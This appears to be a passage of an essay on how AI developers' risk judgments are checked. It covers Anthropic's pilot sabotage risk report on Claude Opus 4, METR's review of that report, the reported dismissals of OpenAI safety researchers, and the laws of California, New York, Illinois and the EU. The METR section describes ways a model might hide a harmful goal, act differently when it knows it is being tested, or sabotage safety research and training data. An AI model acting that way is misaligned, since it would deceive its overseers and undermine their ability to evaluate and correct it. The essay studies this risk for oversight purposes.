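These channels work best for someone who thinks the company broke a rule. If motivated reasoning is the problem, an employee is more likely to complain that managers followed every step and still drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence, which is much harder to present as a violation.

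Where risk assessors work within a company also matters. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved responsibility for areas such as biology and hacking from its Preparedness team to senior staff in existing teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leads for all three risk areas reported to its head of safety. Spreading the work across teams could bring assessors closer to the people who build the models, but it could also make it harder for assessors to disagree as a group.

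### Two reviews of one risk report

In 2025 Anthropic tested a way to have others check its judgment. It wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work or take other harmful actions on its own, and asked an internal team and METR to review it. Anthropic had already determined that the model was below the relevant threshold, so no decision depended on the report. According to *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, this was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

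The internal reviewers were Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. They had all the information the report's authors had, checked the facts and repeated part of the analysis. Anthropic's Sam Bowman, who co-wrote the report, said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team disagreed with some of the report's framing but accepted its conclusion.

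METR had less access but was more independent, since it had no financial relationship with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, some data from earlier tests and the evidence behind Anthropic's threshold decision. METR could also ask the company questions.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model to hide dangerous abilities. It then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether theirs would match. Anthropic allowed this, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. If one employee in five had known of a problem, a single interview would have had an 80 percent chance of missing it, compared with about 11 percent for ten interviews (0.8¹⁰). METR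 also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Opus 4.

METR's questions still turned up an error. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is strong evidence that outside questions are valuable, because the internal team had access to the same information.

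METR agreed that the risk was very low but had three significant disagreements with the argument:

- Anthropic thought Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR answered that a model might be able to conceal a harmful goal quite simply, by never writing it down.
- The model might recognise when it was in a test, so its good behaviour in tests was less reassuring than Anthropic claimed.
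- Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting the training data of later models. Without precautions, even a fairly weak model might manage it.

METR also had nine minor objections. One was that Anthropic had treated the model's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign of limited ability, which METR thought was barely evidence. More usefully for future reports, METR wanted Anthropic to identify the evidence essential to its conclusion, so that readers would know which findings would change it. A company that has to do this in advance will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

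The final version of METR's review listed 12 issues, down from 23 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information but changed nothing. METR found the redactions in the public report reasonable. The Anthropic authors largely agreed with both reviews and thought more time would have resolved some of the disagreements.

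The pilot was an easy test of the method because Opus 4 had limited abilities and Anthropic had little to lose if a reviewer disagreed. It is unclear how either side would behave if an objection could delay a major release. METR is also less independent of the general approach than of the company, since it worked with Karnofsky in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. Anthropic repeated the arrangement for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) saw five passages that the company had removed from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

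### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviews like these depend on employees willing to talk to outsiders. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had described reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

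On October 9, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the violations in detail (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

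The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was part of the job and that OpenAI gave no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

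The public evidence does not show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it something that company rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. It would help to know what the researchers shared, what the rules said about METR, and whether OpenAI had punished other employees for similar breaches.

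The dismissals could weaken outside review even if OpenAI was justified. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators. Employees who do not know what they may tell evaluators are safest saying less than the rules allow. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

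### What the law adds

An outside reviewer can assess whether a company followed its own rules or whether it reached the right conclusion. Anthropic's policy already provides for the first kind of review, which is easier. About once a year, the company hires an outside reviewer to assess "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That reviewer could confirm that the right people had read and approved a Risk Report without assessing whether the report was correct.

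Governments have started to add checks of their own:

| | In force from | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The state's attorney general | Mainly whether the company follows its own framework, but also whether it misleads people about risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | State authorities | Mainly whether the company follows its own framework |
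| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors, every year | Probably mainly whether the company follows its own framework |
| EU code of practice | 2025, with EU enforcement from August 2026 | The EU's AI Office and outside evaluators | Partly the judgment itself |

California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They may change it, but if the change is material they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law would have made Anthropic explain its 2025 changes, but it would not have prevented them. It may even encourage companies to promise less, because it holds them to the commitments they publish.

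SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is the part of the law that most directly addresses a company's judgment. A company that privately thought a model was dangerous could break the law by calling it safe. But the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and people misled by motivated reasoning sincerely believe their conclusions. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as a large developer.

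California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act on them. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes the same concern to an evaluator could have much weaker legal protection.

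New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court might have had to decide whether a company had judged the risk correctly. Lawmakers removed the ban when they agreed on the final text with the governor.

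Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The state's law resembles California's and New York's, which rely on frameworks that the companies write, so auditors will probably concentrate on compliance. That would still be useful, because an auditor might find safeguards that a company had failed to switch on, as happened with Anthropic's contractors, or a required test that nobody had run. But a company could pass the audit and still misjudge what its test results mean.

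An audit's accuracy also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the study, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Safety auditors who depend on a handful of AI companies for their income could face even stronger pressure to please them.

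The EU code of practice requires the closest examination of companies' risk judgments. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold. METR asked Anthropic for something similar in 2025. In most cases, the code also requires independent evaluators to test the model.

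Under the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce the risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can thus overrule a company's conclusion as well as punish a broken promise. It would still need enough experts to dispute a company's reading of its own tests. Outsiders may not learn of a disagreement, because companies send the full reports to the office and publish at most a summary.
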